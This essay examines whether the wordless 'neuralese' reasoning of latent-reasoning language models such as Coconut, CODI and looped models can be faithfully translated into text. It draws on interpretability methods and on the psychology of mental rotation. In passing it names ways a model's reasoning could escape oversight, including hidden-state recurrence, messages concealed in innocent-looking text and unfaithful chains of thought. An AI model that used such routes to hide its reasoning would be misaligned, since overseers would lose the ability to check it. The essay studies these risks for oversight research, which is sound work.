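# Can the latent reasoning of neural networks be put into words?

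## The claim, and how a model can reason without words

Latent reasoning is multi-step reasoning that a language model carries out in lists of numbers inside the network, without writing the steps as text. Most AI models that reason write their steps in a text called a chain of thought, which developers read for signs of error or deceit. Some newer designs do part of this reasoning in the numbers instead. Researchers call such reasoning "neuralese", and they disagree about whether anyone could always translate it into words.

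A short exchange from April 2025 contains most of the disagreement. In *AI #111*, an issue of his weekly AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt on how overseers might lose sight of a model's reasoning. Greenblatt listed recurrence in hidden states, messages concealed in innocent-looking text, and networks that compute more before they write anything. Recurrence worried Greenblatt most, because it would remove direct access to the reasoning in a legible form. On LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers gather, a reader commented under a copy of the issue that there was no cause for worry yet: "We should always be able to translate latent space reasoning" into an equivalent in human language. The claim comes from this commenter, not from Mowshowitz or Greenblatt, and it was prompted by a sentence in which Greenblatt suggests the opposite.

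The commenter did hedge. The translation might be incomplete, though the same holds for the text that existing models write, and a reader who wanted more detail could ask for each part to be expanded, and then the parts of the parts. Or one could translate into program code, preferably Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A reply rejected the whole idea. How, it asked, would one put "rotating multiple shapes in parallel" into text? Current models already refine their answers wordlessly within each step, and nobody can translate that yet. A chain of thought is not always faithful, but the model does use it for serial computation, so someone who reads it sees part of the process that produced the answer. A translation offers an approximation that one hopes is adequate. (Another reply proposed images in place of text.)

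The first commenter's "always" holds only if four conditions are met. The hidden numbers must have a definite content, and natural language must be able to express it. Somebody must be able to find the words from the numbers, at a length people can use. The words must also be faithful, meaning that they report what actually produced the model's behaviour rather than just sounding plausible.

### From a token to a hidden state and back

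A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 used in much of the early work on latent reasoning, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The network looks up each incoming token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers, called the token's embedding. The list then goes through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from the lists at earlier positions in the text, a step called attention, and then transforms the result. The list at one position after one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. In the smallest GPT-2, a hidden state has 768 numbers and the stack has 12 layers. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that the individual numbers have no straightforward correspondence to anything a person would recognise.

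At the top of the stack the model has to turn a hidden state into a token. Write hₜ for the last hidden state at position t, and W for a table with one row of numbers per token in the vocabulary. Then

probabilities of the next token = softmax(W hₜ)

Multiplying by W gives every token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. One run from embeddings to probabilities is called a forward pass.

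A token chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries less than 16 bits, and the essay *Reflections on Neuralese* describes projection and sampling as losing almost all the information in the last layer. The scenario *AI 2027*, as quoted in *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures*, suggests that a model able to pass its hidden states along could transmit over 1,000 times more. This is an upper limit on capacity and doesn't measure how much of it a trained model would use.

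### Why writing helps a model compute

The model keeps the hidden states from earlier positions in memory as well as the tokens, and it can use them through attention. But information in these states moves only upwards through the layers. In a 12-layer model, a result reached at layer 10 while processing one word can directly affect layers 11 and 12 at later words. It can affect layers 1 to 9 only through the token the model writes, which becomes input to the first layer.

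This is why a chain of thought makes a model more capable. Suppose a problem takes thirty steps, each depending on the result of the last, and the network can fit only a few steps into its layers. It will fail in a single pass. If it writes the first result down, the next pass starts with that result as an input and has all its layers free for the following step. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares the text to notes a person jots down during a hard calculation. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, follow earlier theoretical work in saying that looping outputs back to the input increases the network's effective depth.

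On this account the gain comes from the loop, and words are just what current models happen to pass through it. Hao and colleagues argue that words suit this purpose badly. Most tokens in a chain of thought are there for fluency and contribute little to the reasoning, while a few require difficult planning, but the network uses nearly the same amount of computation on each. In his post *Worries about latent reasoning in LLMs* (2025), Caleb Biddulph imagines a researcher tempted to do without the words, who asks why models should have to squeeze their thoughts through "a narrow channel of tokens".

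### Continuous thoughts: Coconut and CODI

Hao and colleagues, most of them at Meta, kept the loop and took out the words. Their system, Coconut (for "chain of continuous thought"), handles text in the usual way until a special marker switches it into latent mode. An ordinary model takes as its next input the embedding of the token it has just drawn. In latent mode Coconut skips the draw and takes the last hidden state itself. With eₜ₊₁ for the input at the next position, the recurrence is

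eₜ₊₁ = hₜ

A hidden state used this way is called a continuous thought. After some number of these thoughts, a second marker switches the model back to text. Hao and colleagues tried training a classifier to decide when to stop, but a fixed number of thoughts worked about as well, and they mostly used that.

A network can't initially make use of its own hidden states as inputs, so Hao and colleagues trained it in stages on written solutions. For a problem whose solution has three written steps, the model first learns to write all three and then the answer. In the next stage, one or more continuous thoughts replace step one, and the model learns to write steps two and three and the answer. Further stages remove the second step and then the third, until only continuous thoughts remain between question and answer. Producing these thoughts involves no random sampling, so the training signal from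 the remaining text can pass back through every thought and adjust the computation that produced it.

Hao and colleagues point out that this training rewards a continuous thought for anything that helps the model predict the text still to come. It does not push the thought to compress the sentence it replaces. The deleted sentence is therefore not a safe guide to translating the thought, even though the thought would not exist without it.

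Coconut had mixed success. *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language* (*Quanta Magazine*, 2025, republished by the AI research institute TRAILS) reports that Coconut and a GPT-2 trained to write out its steps both scored 98.8% on one test of logical reasoning. Coconut beat written reasoning on a harder set of logic puzzles, which Hao and colleagues designed to demand planning. On elementary maths it was right 34% of the time, against 43% for the written version, but it generated about a third as many tokens. Hao suspected that starting from a model already trained on text had held Coconut back.

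CODI, which Zhenyi Shen and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the same recurrence, except that a small extra network adjusts each hidden state before it goes back in. It is trained differently, with one model serving as both teacher and student. The model learns to write out the reasoning and then the answer as the teacher, and to answer the same question directly after a fixed number of continuous thoughts as the student. An additional term in the training objective pulls the student's hidden states at the token just before the answer towards the teacher's at that point. This trains the continuous thoughts to leave the network in roughly the same state as written reasoning would. CODI sets no target for any single thought, and two chains can reach similar states through different steps.

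### Recurrent depth

A looped model, or model with recurrent depth, puts the repetition elsewhere. It runs the same layers several times before it writes a token. Jonas Geiping, Tom Goldstein and colleagues built a well-known example in 2025. Its first layers turn the text so far into an internal representation e. A core block R then updates a state s again and again,

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁)

starting from random noise, and a final group of layers turns the last state into token probabilities. The model has only eight distinct layers: two at the start, four in the core and two at the end. With 32 turns of the core, information passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers on its way to a token. Geiping and colleagues varied the number of turns at random during training, so a user can choose it afterwards. They also needed no written solutions to imitate, since the model learned by predicting ordinary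 text.

Such a model can still write a chain of thought, but it has less need to because it does more computation for each token. According to a report in *The Information* that Hashim discusses, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth.

### A difference of degree

The objector on LessWrong was right that models computed without words before Coconut. Every transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models, does so between one token and the next. According to Hao and colleagues, researchers before Coconut mostly used "latent reasoning" to mean this hidden computation inside an ordinary model. *Reflections on Neuralese* treats a run of continuous thoughts as one extended forward pass, and the thoughts as about as hard to translate as any other hidden states from the middle of a network.

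Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, which builds on work by Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah at Google DeepMind, makes the comparison numerical. The measure is the longest chain of elementary operations that information can go through without passing through text. (Text counts as an interruption because the network first learned its tokens by predicting what people write, and so starts out using them roughly as people do.) For a standard transformer the length of this chain is about

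layers × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 17)

where d is the number of entries in a hidden state, n is the number of tokens in the context, and the brackets mean rounding up. The smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers, 768 entries and a context of 1,024 tokens, comes to 12 × (40 + 10 + 17) = 804. A Coconut-style model multiplies the depth of one pass by the number of latent steps, so six continuous thoughts in that GPT-2 give 4,824. Now take an ordinary model with 80 layers, 8,192 entries and a context of 131,072 tokens. It comes to 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880. A large model that thinks in plain text can thus do more unbroken wordless computation before each token than this small latent reasoner does in its whole chain of thought.

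The gap between the two kinds of design grows as the reasoning gets longer. In the ordinary model every token interrupts the chain, so the figure for a whole session is the same as for one pass, whether the model writes ten tokens or a hundred thousand. Each continuous thought adds a full pass, and each turn of a looped model adds the core block. Redwood Research puts the figure below 17,000 for every open-source model that reasons in text. It expects even fairly small latent reasoning models to go far beyond that if developers let them run on hidden states throughout a long problem. For looped models the change can be slight, since running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as running 120 layers once. The concern is how many more turns a developer might add.

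So if "always" holds, it must also hold for the middle layers of ordinary models. Evidence from those models therefore bears on the claim, and there is much more of it.

### Two ways to study a hidden state

Researchers use two basic tools to find out what a hidden state contains. The first is vocabulary projection, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 as the "logit lens". It applies the model's last step to a hidden state from any layer, multiplying the state by W to see which tokens score highest. For the text "The currency of the country where the Taj Mahal stands is the", the projection might rank "India" near the top in the middle layers and "rupee" only in the last ones. That would suggest that the network finds the country first and then the currency. Hao and colleagues use the same calculation to examine continuous thoughts, although Coconut itself never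 turns those states into tokens.

Projection yields a ranked list of single tokens, not a sentence. The objector on LessWrong had already argued that decoding the model's best guess at the next token is possible but explains nothing. *Reflections on Neuralese* argues that continuous thoughts are worth having only if they carry information that would be lost in conversion to a token, so reading them as tokens will tend to miss the part that makes them useful. A high score for "India" also does not prove that the network used it.

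Causal intervention tests whether the network uses the information in a hidden state. The researcher changes the state while the network is running and observes the effect on the output. In the example, one would run the model on a second text about Mount Fuji, copy the hidden state from the layer and position where "India" appeared to be in the Taj Mahal run, and paste it into the same place in that run. If the model now answers "yen", the state at that place determined which country's currency it looked up. If it still answers "rupee", either the state did not matter or the network also stored the country elsewhere.

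Hao and colleagues mention similar earlier studies of ordinary models. Yang and colleagues (2024) assembled two-step questions of this type and recovered the intermediate answer from the hidden states. Biran and colleagues (2024) then intervened using "back-patching". They took a hidden state from a later layer, inserted it at an earlier one and let the network continue from there. When this corrects a wrong answer, the network had probably worked out the intermediate answer too late, with too few layers left for the second step.

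An intervention shows that a state matters without showing what it represents. The swap from India to Japan is easy to interpret because the researcher chose two texts that differ in one way we can name. For a continuous thought, there may be no such pair. An edit can also insert a combination of numbers that the network would never produce by itself, and the network's response may then reveal little about how it normally works.

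## What it would mean to translate a hidden state

The objector on LessWrong asked how anyone would put several rotating shapes into text. The answer depends on what counts as a translation, which even one flat shape on a grid is enough to show. The word could mean at least five different things. The claim that latent reasoning is always translatable is trivially true under the least demanding meaning and doubtful under the most demanding.

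Name each cell of the grid by its column x and its row y. An upright L fills the cells (0, 0), (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 0). A quarter turn anticlockwise about (0, 0) moves the cell (x, y) to (−y, x), so the turned L fills

(0, 0), (−1, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1)

with its long arm pointing left and its short arm pointing up. The mirror image of the L has its foot on the other side, at (−1, 0) instead of (1, 0). After the same quarter turn it fills

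(0, 0), (−1, 0), (−2, 0), (0, −1)

and differs from the turned L in a single cell.

Suppose a network receives the upright L and a second figure, and has to decide whether the second figure is the L turned or its mirror image turned. The second figure in fact fills the same cells as the turned L. Partway through the computation, one hidden state stores the result of turning the L. Real hidden states are much longer, but let this one have eight numbers, two per cell. Let the two numbers be x + y and x − y, since a network has no reason to store a position in the form a person would choose. The state is then

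h = (0, 0, −1, −1, −2, −2, 1, −1)

and for the turned mirror image the last two numbers would be −1 and 1.

### Transcription

The least demanding translation writes out the state's numbers in English words, such as "zero, zero, minus one, minus one." We can test this by typing the numbers back into the network and checking whether the computation continues as before. It always will, because a computer stores every number with finitely many digits, whether the state has eight numbers or the 768 of a GPT-2 state. The commenter's "always" is therefore correct for this kind of translation, but a reader of the printout would not learn that the state concerned a shape, let alone an L.

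### Informational equivalence

A more interesting standard comes from the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who addressed a dispute about mental images in *On the Forms of Mental Representation* (1978). Simon argued that no language for describing a representation is neutral, because any description is itself another representation. We can still compare two representations, which are informationally equivalent if each can be constructed from the other without loss. The Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent box, is not informationally equivalent to what a viewer sees in it. The viewer sees one particular square as the front. Anyone who knows the viewer's interpretation can reproduce the drawing, but the drawing fits two interpretations, so no one can tell from the drawing alone which one the viewer has.

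A sentence listing the four cells of the turned L passes the test against h if the reader knows how the network stores positions. The original question, "Take this upright L and turn it a quarter turn anticlockwise", also passes. A reader can work out all eight numbers by turning the L, and can recover the upright L from the eight numbers by turning it back.

Something similar holds for real language models. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states at the last token of a standard transformer. The squared distance between the two states is a function of the network's parameters, and it is smooth enough that it must be either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameters that a random draw has zero probability of hitting. It isn't zero everywhere,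 because some parameters give the two prompts different states. Randomly chosen starting parameters therefore almost surely separate the prompts, and they showed that training by gradient descent preserves the separation. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same state.

Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, recovers the prompt from the hidden states at every position of one layer. For the first position, it tries tokens from the vocabulary until one reproduces the observed state, then keeps that token and moves to the next position. A ten-token prompt to GPT-2 would take at most about 500,000 trials. Recovery from the last state alone is possible in principle, but the researchers left an efficient method for later work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also attributes the difficulty to computation, since the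 states determine a single input.

The network turns the prompt into hidden states, and SIPIT recovers the prompt from them, so the two contain the same information. By this standard, the prompt is a lossless translation of everything the network computed while reading it, even though the user wrote it before the network had computed anything. The theorem covers prompts made of tokens, not continuous thoughts. But Coconut makes no random draws in latent mode, so the prompt and the number of thoughts still determine every state that follows. An overseer who wants to know how the model reached its answer needs more than the inputs that determine its states.

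### Same content

The question about the L describes an upright figure and gives an instruction, whereas h represents the figure that results from following it. "The long arm points left, and the short arm points up from its right-hand end" describes that figure too, so it seems a better translation of h than the question. To defend that judgement, we need a rule for deciding what a list of numbers represents.

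Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, proposed such a rule seven years before Coconut. They trained pairs of artificial agents to cooperate in games by sending each other lists of 64 numbers, which they called neuralese. There were no bilingual speakers and no parallel texts from which to learn a dictionary. Andreas and colleagues instead took the meaning of a message to be the belief it induces in a listener about the speaker's situation. Write z for the message, xₐ for what the speaker observes and x_b for what the listener observes. The belief is

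β(z, x_b) = p(xₐ | z, x_b) = p(z | xₐ) p(xₐ, x_b) / Σ p(z | x′ₐ) p(x′ₐ, x_b)

where the sum runs over everything the speaker might have observed. The listener weighs each possible situation by how likely a speaker in it would be to send z. A candidate phrase z′ then gets the score

q(z, z′) = average of D( β(z, x_b) ‖ β(z′, x_b) )

over the contexts in which the two messages are likely. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two beliefs are identical and grows as they move apart. The translation of z is the phrase with the lowest score.

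Suppose the speaker can see only the turned L or the turned mirror image, and its message leaves the listener 90% sure of the L. If the phrase "short arm up" leaves a listener 80% sure, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.037. "Three in a row" fits both figures and leaves the listener at 50%, for a divergence of about 0.37, so the method translates the message as "short arm up".

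Andreas and colleagues considered defining meaning by what the listener does instead, but rejected the idea. In their example, one language has a word for every shape, and another can only distinguish few sides from many. The listener has to pull a lever according to the shape's size. "Many" gives the listener the most accurate belief about a hexagon, but "few" happens to make the listener pull the right lever. A translator judged only by the listener's actions would therefore have to choose "few", even though it misdescribes the hexagon.

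*Translating Neuralese* tested the method on three games. In the first, a speaker had to indicate one of two colours, and in the second, one of two photographs of birds. In the third, two cars that could not see each other had to cross a map without colliding. The English phrases came from people describing colours and birds, and from nearly 400 driving games between paid volunteers. The listener was a simple program fitted to human data, which agreed with people's judgements 83% of the time on colours and 77% on the other two tasks. It had to guess which of two situations the speaker was in. The table gives the paper's results as percentages of correct guesses, where chance is 50%. *Direct* translation means choosing the phrase most likely to occur in the same situations as the message, much as ordinary machine translation would.

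| Game | Agents using neuralese | Translated by belief | Translated directly | Random phrase | Human speaker's words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 100 | 86 | 72 | 50 | 83 |
| Birds | 95 | 75 | 57 | 50 | 77 |
| Driving | 85 | 57 | 45 | 50 | 77 |

In the two simple games, the translated messages were about as informative as human speech. In the driving game, they were little better than chance, though the agents understood each other well. The translation lost something that those messages conveyed, and we cannot tell from the scores alone whether English had no phrase for it, the people playing had not used one, or the method failed to find it.

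Andreas and colleagues also proved a guarantee for a simplified game with one message, one action and a reward between 0 and 1. If the listener always takes the best action given its belief, and the translation has a score of at most D, then

expected reward with translation ≥ expected reward without it − √(2D)

The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which says that the probabilities assigned by two beliefs with divergence D differ by at most √(D/2). Swapping one belief for the other can therefore change an expected reward by no more than that amount. The proof makes this swap twice, once to reach the belief on which the translated listener acts and once to return to the true odds, so the total loss is at most 2√(D/2) = √(2D). This limit is 0.27 for "short arm up" and 0.86 for "three in a row", though a limit as high as 0.86 guarantees very little.

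The method always returns a phrase, even when none of the available phrases fits well. For birds, it could choose only from the 50 most frequent two-word descriptions. It also needs a model of which situations prompt which messages. Such a model is much easier to build for a game than for a hidden state in the middle of a long calculation, where the only "listener" is the next step of the same network. Andreas and colleagues suggest that one could treat the two halves of many networks as speaker and listener, but they did not try it.

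*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2025), sets a higher goal. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a network, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the whole sentence still wouldn't show whether it was a goal, a belief or a supposition. So Chalmers wants to recover propositional attitudes, meaning a proposition together with the system's stance towards it. The paper's challenge, "thought logging", is to build a program that takes a full computational description of an AI system and lists its attitudes as they change. In the sample log, a chess player has the goal of winning, judges with confidence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, adopts that move as a goal and makes it. For the L, an entry might read "judges, with confidence 0.9, that the second figure is the first one turned".

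To decide what belongs in the log, Chalmers turns to philosophical theories of mental content, most of which are based on information, use or both. A state carries information about the turned L if it varies with where the turned L would lie. It has the right use if later processing uses it to represent that figure. Chalmers cites a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello in 2023. A simple classifier could identify the piece on each square from the network's activity. When the researchers changed that activity to represent a white piece on e4 instead of a black one, the network's moves suited the altered board.

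Chalmers has several doubts about the project and expects it to take decades. No complete theory of content exists. Theories based on the information a state carries work well for perception but less well for concepts like addition or democracy, and theories based on how a state is used often leave its content undetermined. It can also be hard to say what proposition a network believes. In one experiment, researchers edited a network so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It then advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but when asked which tower is in Rome, it did not name the Eiffel Tower. A log could also never be complete, since anyone who believes p arguably believes "p or q" for every q.

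Chalmers allows for propositions that neither our language nor the system's can express, and a log would need new notation to record them. He also counts mental pictures and maps as "generalized" attitudes, whose content might be a spatial structure. On this view, a hidden state can have a definite content, and even be recorded in the log, when no English sentence expresses it.

### Computational equivalence

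If the network stores the second figure in the same form as h, it can compare the two by subtraction. If all eight differences are zero, the figures match. If the second figure were the turned mirror image, the last two differences would be 2 and −2. The original question is informationally equivalent to h, but a reader who has only the question must carry out the turn before comparing anything.

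Under Simon's stricter standard, two representations are computationally equivalent if they support the same inferences with about the same amount of computation. In *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, Larkin and Simon (1987) measured the difference in computation between two representations of a problem with three pulleys and two weights, where the task is to find the ratio of the weights when everything hangs still. One was a list of formal sentences, and the other was a diagram in which a program could go straight from any object to those touching it. Both versions used the same physics and took the same seven steps to the answer. If the first weight is 1, the rope over its pulley has tension 1 on both sides, so that pulley pulls on the next rope with a force of 2. The next rope runs under another pulley and holds it up with a force of 2 on each side. The second weight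 hangs from this pulley and from the end of the first rope, so it weighs 4 + 1 = 5.

With the sentences, the program had to search the list at each step for the facts it needed, and it examined 138 items in all. With the diagram it needed almost no search, because those facts were at the current location or next to it. In a geometry problem, most of the work was recognising what was there. The proof required many points, segments and angles that were missing from the written statement. The program took 41 steps to add 78 items of the kind a person sees at once in a drawing, and only five more steps to complete the proof. Larkin and Simon concluded that diagrams help because they organise information well, even when they contain no more information than the sentences.

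Waszek (2023), in *Informational equivalence but computational differences*, objects that such comparisons hold only for a particular way of using a representation. A university that shelves its student files by number can find a file quickly by number but slowly by name, and shelving by name reverses this. Larkin and Simon modelled "the diagram" as a quick way to find neighbouring objects, which a table could also provide. The question of whether a text is computationally equivalent to a hidden state therefore makes sense only for a specified reader and task. For one small L, a person can match a written list of four cells against another list almost at once. Given twenty figures, a network might compare them all in a single pass, while the person would have to go through them one by one.

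The test would measure how many steps or how much time answering each of a fixed set of questions takes from the state and from the text. The claim that latent reasoning is always translatable almost certainly fails this test, because even the sentences and the diagram of a pulley problem fail it. This need not count against the LessWrong commenter, who proposed a text that readers could expand part by part, and so assumed that they would have time to read it.

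### Faithful explanation

The L problem can be solved without turning anything. If a figure's long arm, measured from the corner, is (a, b) and its short arm is (c, d), then ad − bc is negative for the L and positive for its mirror image, however the figure is turned. For the upright L, the arms are (0, 2) and (1, 0), which gives 0 × 0 − 2 × 1 = −2. For the second figure, they are (−2, 0) and (0, 1), which also gives −2. For the turned mirror image, they are (−2, 0) and (0, −1), which gives 2. A network that had learned this shortcut could answer every such question by comparing signs.

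Suppose that a translation of the network's reasoning reads "I turned the first figure a quarter turn anticlockwise, and it matched the second". Everything in it about the figures is correct, and the network may even contain the state h with the content described. But if the answer came from the shortcut, h did not contribute to it and the translation is unfaithful.

Only a causal intervention can separate these cases. The researcher changes the last two numbers of h from 1 and −1 to −1 and 1, so that h stores the turned mirror image, and lets the network continue. If the answer switches to "mirror image", it depended on the turned figure. If the answer stays the same, h probably played no part in it, unless the network holds a second copy of the figure elsewhere.

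Chalmers cites 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues which suggests that written chains of thought often misstate why a model gave its answer, and adds that they probably leave out much of what goes on inside the model. A text written afterwards about hidden reasoning plays no part in the computation, and Chalmers sees even less reason to expect it to be accurate.

Faithfulness does not require the other kinds of equivalence. "It compared the handedness of the two figures" would be a faithful account of the shortcut, even though nobody could rebuild a hidden state from it. Faithfulness is demanding because it depends on causes, which we cannot establish from the state or the text without an experiment on the network.

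### The argument for translatability

An overseer would want a text that is faithful and has the same content as the hidden states. An argument that such a text is always available would have the four conditions on the commenter's "always" as its premises.

1. The hidden states a model reasons with have definite content.
2. Natural language can express any such content.
3. Someone can find the expressing text from the state, at a length people can use.
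4. A text found in this way reports what drove the model's answer.

The premises are separate, and evidence for one may not support the next. The Othello experiment supports the first, at least for states that track a board. The second, that every content has words, is a claim about language as much as about networks. SIPIT does not establish the third, because the text it reliably recovers from hidden states is the prompt. A printout of the numbers is just as easy to obtain and does not express their content in words either. The fourth can fail even when a description is correct and readable, because the description can still give the wrong reason for an answer, as the unused h shows.

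Each premise covers every state a model reasons with, so one counterexample to any of them defeats the argument that latent reasoning can always be translated. It would not show that latent reasoning can never be translated, because the premises might still hold for most states, or for those that matter to an overseer. An overseer who wants to know whether a model intends to cheat may need only one faithful sentence about that intention, even if the rest of the state is never put into words.

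## Mental rotation and the dispute over pictures and propositions

The objector on LessWrong gave rotating shapes as an example of thought that text could not express. Psychologists have studied this kind of thought since the early 1970s, and for most of that time they have disagreed about its form. On one view, the mental representation of a rotating shape is depictive: its parts stand for parts of the shape and preserve their spatial relations, as in a picture. On the other view, it is propositional: it consists of structured symbols that, like sentences, are true or false of the shape.

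The dispute bears on the second premise of the argument for translatability, that natural language can express any content a hidden state has. The objection to this premise seems to have some merit if people imagine a turning shape in something like pictures, but if they imagine even that in something like sentences, it is hard to see what could not be put into words.

### How fast people turn shapes in their heads

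Shepard and Metzler (1971), in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, measured how long people take to recognise a shape from a different angle. Each of their eight adult subjects saw 1,600 pairs of line drawings over eight to ten one-hour sessions. Every drawing showed ten cubes joined face to face to form an arm with three right-angled bends. The two drawings showed the same object in half of the pairs and mirror-image objects, generally also rotated, in the rest. Because the differing objects were mirror images, subjects could not tell them apart by a single distinctive feature. Subjects pulled a right-hand lever for "same" and a left-hand lever for "different".

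The objects in a "same" pair differed by 0°, 20°, 40° and so on up to 180°. Response time rose with the angle in a straight line, from about 1 second at 0° to between 4 and 6 seconds at 180°, depending on the subject. This fits

response time = 1 second + angle / rate

Shepard and Metzler estimated the average rate of mental rotation at roughly 60° per second. With 1 second added for the time that doesn't depend on the angle, a half turn takes 1 + 180/60 = 4 seconds. A subject who needed 6 seconds must have rotated at only about 36° per second. Response time increased linearly with the angle for each subject individually, and only 3.2% of all answers were wrong.

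People seemed to compare the drawings as solid objects, not flat patterns. In half of the "same" pairs, one drawing was the other turned on the page. In the rest, the object had turned in depth, which shortens some segments of the arm in the drawing and lengthens others. This changes the drawing in a much more complicated way, but people took no longer to match these pairs. All eight subjects said they saw solid objects and imagined turning one until it lined up with the other. They took 3.8 seconds on average to answer "different", and typically reported lining up one end of the arm and then finding that the other end did not match.

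A straight line doesn't prove that anything in the mind passes through the angles in between, because larger angles might just be harder to work out, as larger sums are. Lynn Cooper, who had worked with Shepard, tested this in 1976. She knew from an earlier experiment how fast each subject mentally rotated a set of irregular polygons. In the new one, subjects imagined a polygon turning clockwise inside an empty circle until a test shape appeared there, then judged whether it was the same polygon or its mirror image. Cooper used each subject's rate to predict the angle the imagined polygon would have reached by then. Subjects answered quickly when the test shape appeared at the predicted angle, however far the imagined polygon had turned. At other angles, they took longer the further the test shape was from the predicted one. This held even for angles at which they had never seen the polygon.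 Something in the subject's head therefore goes through states that match the intermediate orientations, in order and at a steady pace.

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn (2002), in *Mental imagery*, reviews evidence that people often turn complicated figures piece by piece rather than as a whole. Just and Carpenter tracked eye movements in 1976 and found that people looked back and forth between the two figures, checking one feature after another. Hochberg and Gellman used simpler flat figures in 1977, and the effect of angle disappeared when the figures had obvious landmarks. In Pylyshyn's own experiments, people judged whether a tilted test figure was part of a larger one. The apparent speed of rotation depended on the complexity of the figure and the difficulty of the comparison. Neither should have mattered if people had been turning a rigid picture as a whole. Cooper, however,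 had found that the complexity of her polygons did not affect the rate. People probably use more than one method. *Mental Rotation*, a study of children's eye movements, notes that a person can turn the whole figure, match it part by part or combine the two.

### Scanning an imagined map

Stephen Kosslyn, Thomas Ball and Brian Reiser found a similar pattern for distance in 1978. Their subjects memorised a map of an island with seven landmarks, then pictured it and focused on one landmark. When they heard the name of another, they pressed a button as soon as they could "see" it in the image. They took longer when the two landmarks were farther apart on the map.

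Kosslyn took such results as evidence that images have something like distance built into them. If the distances were stored as a list of sentences instead, a program should be able to look up "the church is nine centimetres from the beach" as quickly as "the church is two centimetres from the beach", since both sentences have the same number of words.

In a 1994 passage that Pylyshyn quotes at length, Kosslyn describes a depictive representation as one that specifies where points lie in a space and what value each has. This space could be like an array in a computer, whose entries may be scattered across its memory, as long as the processes using the array treat some entries as neighbours and others as far apart. Kosslyn's theory therefore did not require a literal picture in the head. A depictive representation also makes the shape of the empty space around an object available, and it must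 give any shape it represents some size and orientation.

### Pylyshyn's alternative

Pylyshyn had opposed the picture theory since 1973. One of his early objections was that mental images come already interpreted. A person who half remembers a dinner may forget who sat next to whom, but the memory is not missing a corner like a torn photograph.

Pylyshyn's main objection to the scanning experiments was that people may be acting out what they know. When asked to picture a map and look from the church to the beach, they try to reproduce what looking across a real map would be like. They know that greater distances take longer to cross, so they let more time pass. Pylyshyn calls this tacit knowledge, because people can have it without being able to state it. He compares the experimenter to someone studying a sealed box that emits long and short pulses. Two short pulses usually come before a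 single short one, except after the sequence long-short-long-short. The box is transmitting English words in Morse code, so the pattern comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c" and not from the box's wiring. Pylyshyn argues that the times in a scanning experiment likewise reflect people's beliefs about the world, and are not evidence about the format of their images.

If the times come from what people think they are simulating, a new task or new instructions should easily abolish the effect of distance, which should not happen if the times come from the machinery of imagery. Pylyshyn calls a result "cognitively penetrable" when changing someone's beliefs or goals changes the result in a way that makes sense given the new beliefs or goals. He and Liam Bannon showed people a map with a light at each landmark, where switching one light on switched the previous one off. When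 people then imagined this map and pressed a button on "seeing" each new light, distance had no effect on their times. In another experiment, people focused on one place in their image and then gave its compass direction from a second place. This required shifting their attention to the second place, but nothing in the task suggested travelling there, and distance again had no effect.

Rotation is harder to explain this way. In 1981 Pylyshyn argued that instructions and task details could alter mental rotation as well as scanning. By 2002 he considered rotation "probably not cognitively penetrable" and no longer offered tacit knowledge as a straightforward explanation. Instead he appealed to limits on working memory. A person who can handle only small turns, or only one part at a time, has to repeat the operation, and a larger angle takes more repetitions.

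That explanation works without any picture. Take the upright L from the earlier example, and suppose that the mind stores it as four statements, one for each filled cell. A procedure replaces the coordinates in each statement by

(x, y) → (x cos 10° − y sin 10°, x sin 10° + y cos 10°)

and then repeats. After one step, the tip of the long arm has moved from (0, 2) to about (−0.35, 1.97), and after nine steps it has reached (−2, 0). A half turn takes eighteen steps, so time rises with the angle in a straight line. The procedure would also pass Cooper's test, since it goes through the orientations in between.

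The strongest form of the propositional view can accept that people rotate shapes and that doing so takes time. Pylyshyn's "null hypothesis" is that thinking in images uses the same kind of representation as other thinking, and differs only in being about how things look. He admits that he does not believe this in his "heart of hearts". But he claims that nobody has yet said clearly how images differ, so the evidence gives no reason to reject the simpler view.

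### Kosslyn's replies and the evidence from the brain

Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis (2002) answered that tacit knowledge is at best an incomplete explanation of the findings, and that the differences between imagery and perception are as compatible with the depictive view as the similarities are. They also complained that it was unclear what sort of theory Pylyshyn was proposing. This complaint has some force, because the step-by-step procedure for the L predicts a straight line as a result of its steps all being the same size. If the data had shown a curve, one could have chosen different steps to fit it, whereas the process Shepard and Metzler's subjects described would produce a straight line without that adjustment.

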